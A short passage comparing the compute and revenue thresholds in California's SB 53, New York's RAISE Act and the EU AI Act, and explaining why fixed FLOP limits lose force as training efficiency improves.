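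Later laws mostly avoid the problem of basing thresholds on compute cost. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, but it reserves its strictest duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's legislature kept a $100 million compute-cost threshold in the RAISE Act passed in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes modelled on the California law before signing it that December. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, whatever the compute cost.

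A limit set in FLOP doesn't depend on a price, but as software improves, developers can train equally capable models without reaching it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would have to keep lowering such limits, because developers need 3 to 60 times less compute each year for the same ability. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10^25 after one year at the slow end of that range, and to under 2 × 10^24 at the fast end. A revenue limit is easier to check than one based on compute or its price, but a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell would stay under it however much it spent on training.
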